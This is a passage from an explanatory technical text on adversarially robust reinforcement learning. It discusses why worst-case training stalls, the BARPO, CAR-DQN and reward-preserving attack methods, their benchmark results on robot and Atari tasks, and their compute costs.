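Li and colleagues argue that training gets stuck at mediocre robust policies because the gradual routes to better ones pass through fragile policies, whose return the adversary sharply reduces.

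Their example has two states, here called poor and rich, and two actions, effort and rest. In the poor state, effort gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to the rich state with probability 0.3, while rest gives −0.1 and leads there with probability 0.01. Every step in the rich state gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent stays there with probability 0.8 after effort and 0.01 after rest. The adversary may report either state at any time. The table gives returns for $\gamma=0.9$, with each state equally likely at the start.

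| Policy | No adversary | Worst false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Effort only in the rich state | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Effort only in the poor state | −2.09 | −2.09 |
| Always effort | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Effort is the best action in both states, so constant effort is optimal and unaffected by false reports. An agent that starts with constant rest can reach this policy through ordinary training by learning effort first in the rich state, then in the poor one.

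The adversary blocks this route because it can swap the reports and lower the agent's return as soon as the agent becomes more likely to choose effort in the rich state than in the poor one. Making effort more likely in both states doesn't help at first either, since an agent that chooses effort with probability 0.35 in both earns −0.94. About a third of the starting policies therefore got stuck at constant rest.

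Li and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for worst-case training, but it guarantees only that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ updates, down to a floor set by the adversary's errors. The gradient can be small at a poor policy as well as a good one. The proof also assumes smoothness and convexity, which they acknowledge may not hold for neural networks.

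The robot experiments do show that optimization failed. An agent trained only for the worst case should have the highest worst-case return, but on all four tasks another method in the same study had a higher one. It is less certain that traps like the one in the example caused this, because nobody can map the objective of a network with thousands of weights. The adversary also did not plan ahead. For each recorded action, it looked for the observation that most reduced PPO's objective at that step.

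### Training against a less harmful adversary

The method that scored higher is BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization). It replaces the most harmful observation with the one that changes the policy most:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s'\in B(s)}\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot|s')\big)$$

SA-PPO searches for the same observation $\hat s$ but penalizes the change in the policy there. BARPO instead trains the agent to choose good actions at $\hat s$, and its full version also keeps PPO's ordinary objective.

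In the two-state example, this adversary removes the trap. It swaps the reports whenever the agent's policy differs between the states, even when the swap helps the agent, so the agent can again learn in two stages. It first learns to exert effort when the report is "poor", which it now receives in the rich state, and then when the report is "rich". The most harmful adversary would stop swapping after the first stage.

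Each cell below gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under six attacks. Values marked ≈ follow from percentages that Li and colleagues report.

| Task | PPO | Worst case only | Worst case plus ordinary objective | BARPO without ordinary objective | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081, 79 | 2,101, 1,001 | 3,699, 1,130 | 3,675, 1,037 | 3,684, 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662, 336 | 2,095, 1,270 | 4,206, 2,496 | 4,287, 3,473 | 4,732, 2,699 |
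| HalfCheetah | 5,048, −213 | 1,412, 1,079 | 4,997, ≈1,090 | 3,619, 3,337 | 4,837, 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381, −3,107 | 1,709, 1,648 | ≈5,390, 1,185 | 3,647, 2,659 | 5,024, 2,825 |

Adding the ordinary objective to worst-case training recovered most or all of the lost nominal return, raising it from 551 to 6,035 on Humanoid. SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR all keep an ordinary objective, so the losses of 32% to 72% apply to a more extreme form of training. The choice of adversary mattered more for the return under attack. With the ordinary objective included, BARPO's worst return was higher than worst-case training's on every task, by 8% on Walker2d and by much more on HalfCheetah and Ant.

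BARPO's nominal return ranged from 7% below PPO's to 20% above it. Its return under the worst attack was higher than those of the retrained SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR agents on all four tasks, though by only 4% on Hopper. That return was still 34% to 64% below BARPO's nominal return.

A trade-off remains within BARPO, as its results with different weights on the robust objective show.

| Weight | HalfCheetah, nominal | HalfCheetah, worst | Ant, nominal | Ant, worst |
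|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 | 749 | 5,596 | 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 | 3,181 | 5,557 | 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 | 3,436 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers nominal return by 296 points and raises return under attack by 2,432, so average return improves if attacks hit more than 11% of episodes. Raising it again to 1.0 lowers nominal return by 994 and raises return under attack by only 255, so average return improves only if attacks hit more than 80% of episodes. This pattern did not appear on Hopper, where the lowest weight gave the lowest scores on both measures.

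### Reducing the largest error

CAR-DQN, which Li and colleagues introduced before BARPO, tries to avoid the loss by making the network less brittle. DQN learns by reducing its Bellman error, the gap between the score of an action and the reward plus the discounted score of the best next action:

$$\left|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right|$$

Ordinary training reduces only the average of this error. In the earlier example of a network that is wrong in 20 narrow intervals, an error of 10 in those intervals and 0 elsewhere gives an average of 0.02. CAR-DQN minimizes an approximation to the largest error, because computing the exact maximum over a continuous state space is impractical.

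Li and colleagues report that their approach improves both nominal and attacked returns. They tested it on Atari games and, in a PPO version, on MuJoCo tasks. The standard Atari tests leave little room for improvement. At an attack budget of 1/255, RADIAL's agents already score about as much under attack on Freeway and BankHeist as undefended DQN agents score without an attack. Larger budgets, or robots with continuous torques, are a harder test of whether a defense can avoid a loss of return.

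### Limiting the harm instead of the perturbation

If the only route to the goal crosses a narrow bridge, an adversary that hides the edges makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* therefore limits how much return the adversary may take away. For every state and action, an attack must satisfy

$$Q_{\text{attack}}\ge Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\left(Q_{\text{nominal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\right),$$

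where each $Q$ is the value under the best policy for those conditions. Suppose an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one. At $\alpha=0.6$, the adversary must leave at least 68 within reach. It can use large perturbations in open ground but only small ones on the bridge.

The share $\alpha$ also determines how much nominal return the agent will give up for safety. Apart from small correction terms, the agent switches to a safer action if the worst-case gain exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the nominal loss. Switching from the risky action (9 nominally, 7 at worst) to the safe one (always 8) lowers the nominal return by 1 and raises the worst-case return by 1, so the agent switches only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

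A very large uncertainty set can make the agent less cautious. If the worst attack destroys all reward in every state, all actions are equally bad in the worst case, so the agent chooses between them by nominal value alone. It may learn to recover from errors, but it has no reason to choose a safer route.

To apply the idea to neural networks, the method trains a critic to estimate the return at each attack strength. At every step, it finds the largest strength that preserves the required share of the return, then draws a strength at random so that 99% of draws fall below that limit. The average draw, before clipping, is 22% of the limit, so training is considerably milder than one would expect from $\alpha$.

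The experiments cover observation attacks on HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly near that strength, which supports the view that an unsuitable budget is itself harmful. Across the main range of tests, including the one without perturbations, agents trained with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than those trained with fixed or uniformly random strengths. However, the test attacks used only random directions or single gradient steps, so it is unclear how the agents would perform against a learned adversary.

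### Whether perfect training would remove the cost

Li and colleagues argue that, in most practical tasks, robustness and optimality are aligned in principle. This follows from their theorem that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust one, provided false reports never change which action is best. BARPO's results are consistent with the claim, but the defended agents were compared with PPO agents that were far from optimal.

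On HalfCheetah, BARPO's nominal return is 4% below that of the PPO agent in the same study but 32% below the 7,117 that PPO scored in 2021. Undefended TD3 scored 9,745 in the tests of altered actions. A defense can therefore match the PPO agent in its own study and still give up much of the return that a better learner could collect. The gains on Humanoid may likewise mean only that the penalty helped a mediocre learner.

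Even with perfect optimization, some costs would remain:

- False reports can hide differences that matter. In the ring of three states, an agent without memory that chooses by coin flip earns 50 whether or not anyone attacks, while the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 without an attack.
- The theorem does not cover altered actions or dynamics. The robot that takes a detour to avoid the path along the edge earns 7 instead of 10 whenever nothing takes over its controls.
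- Some defenses restrict the policy itself. A strict Lipschitz limit can rule out the best policy, and the noise in policy smoothing can hide details the agent needs.

### Computation and tuning

Robust training also takes more computation. A BARPO agent took about 2 hours to train on each of the three smaller tasks and 9 hours on Ant, roughly twice as long as an ordinary PPO agent. According to Li and colleagues, SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR have a similar overhead. The reward-preserving method added 30 million steps of adversarial training to an agent that had already trained for 20 million steps. Few studies give the undefended agent the same extra computation. Doing so might raise its nominal return and make the defended agent's return look worse by comparison.

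Tuning multiplies the compute required. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.3 for BARPO on the three smaller tasks and 1.0 on Ant. Training 17 agents at each of three weights on all four tasks would take about 765 hours. A designer also has to attack the candidates before choosing among them. On HalfCheetah, nominal return alone would favor a weight of 0.1, but the worst return at that weight was only 749. Thorough attacks, such as the search with 2,328 attackers described in the first section, can take more compute than the training.
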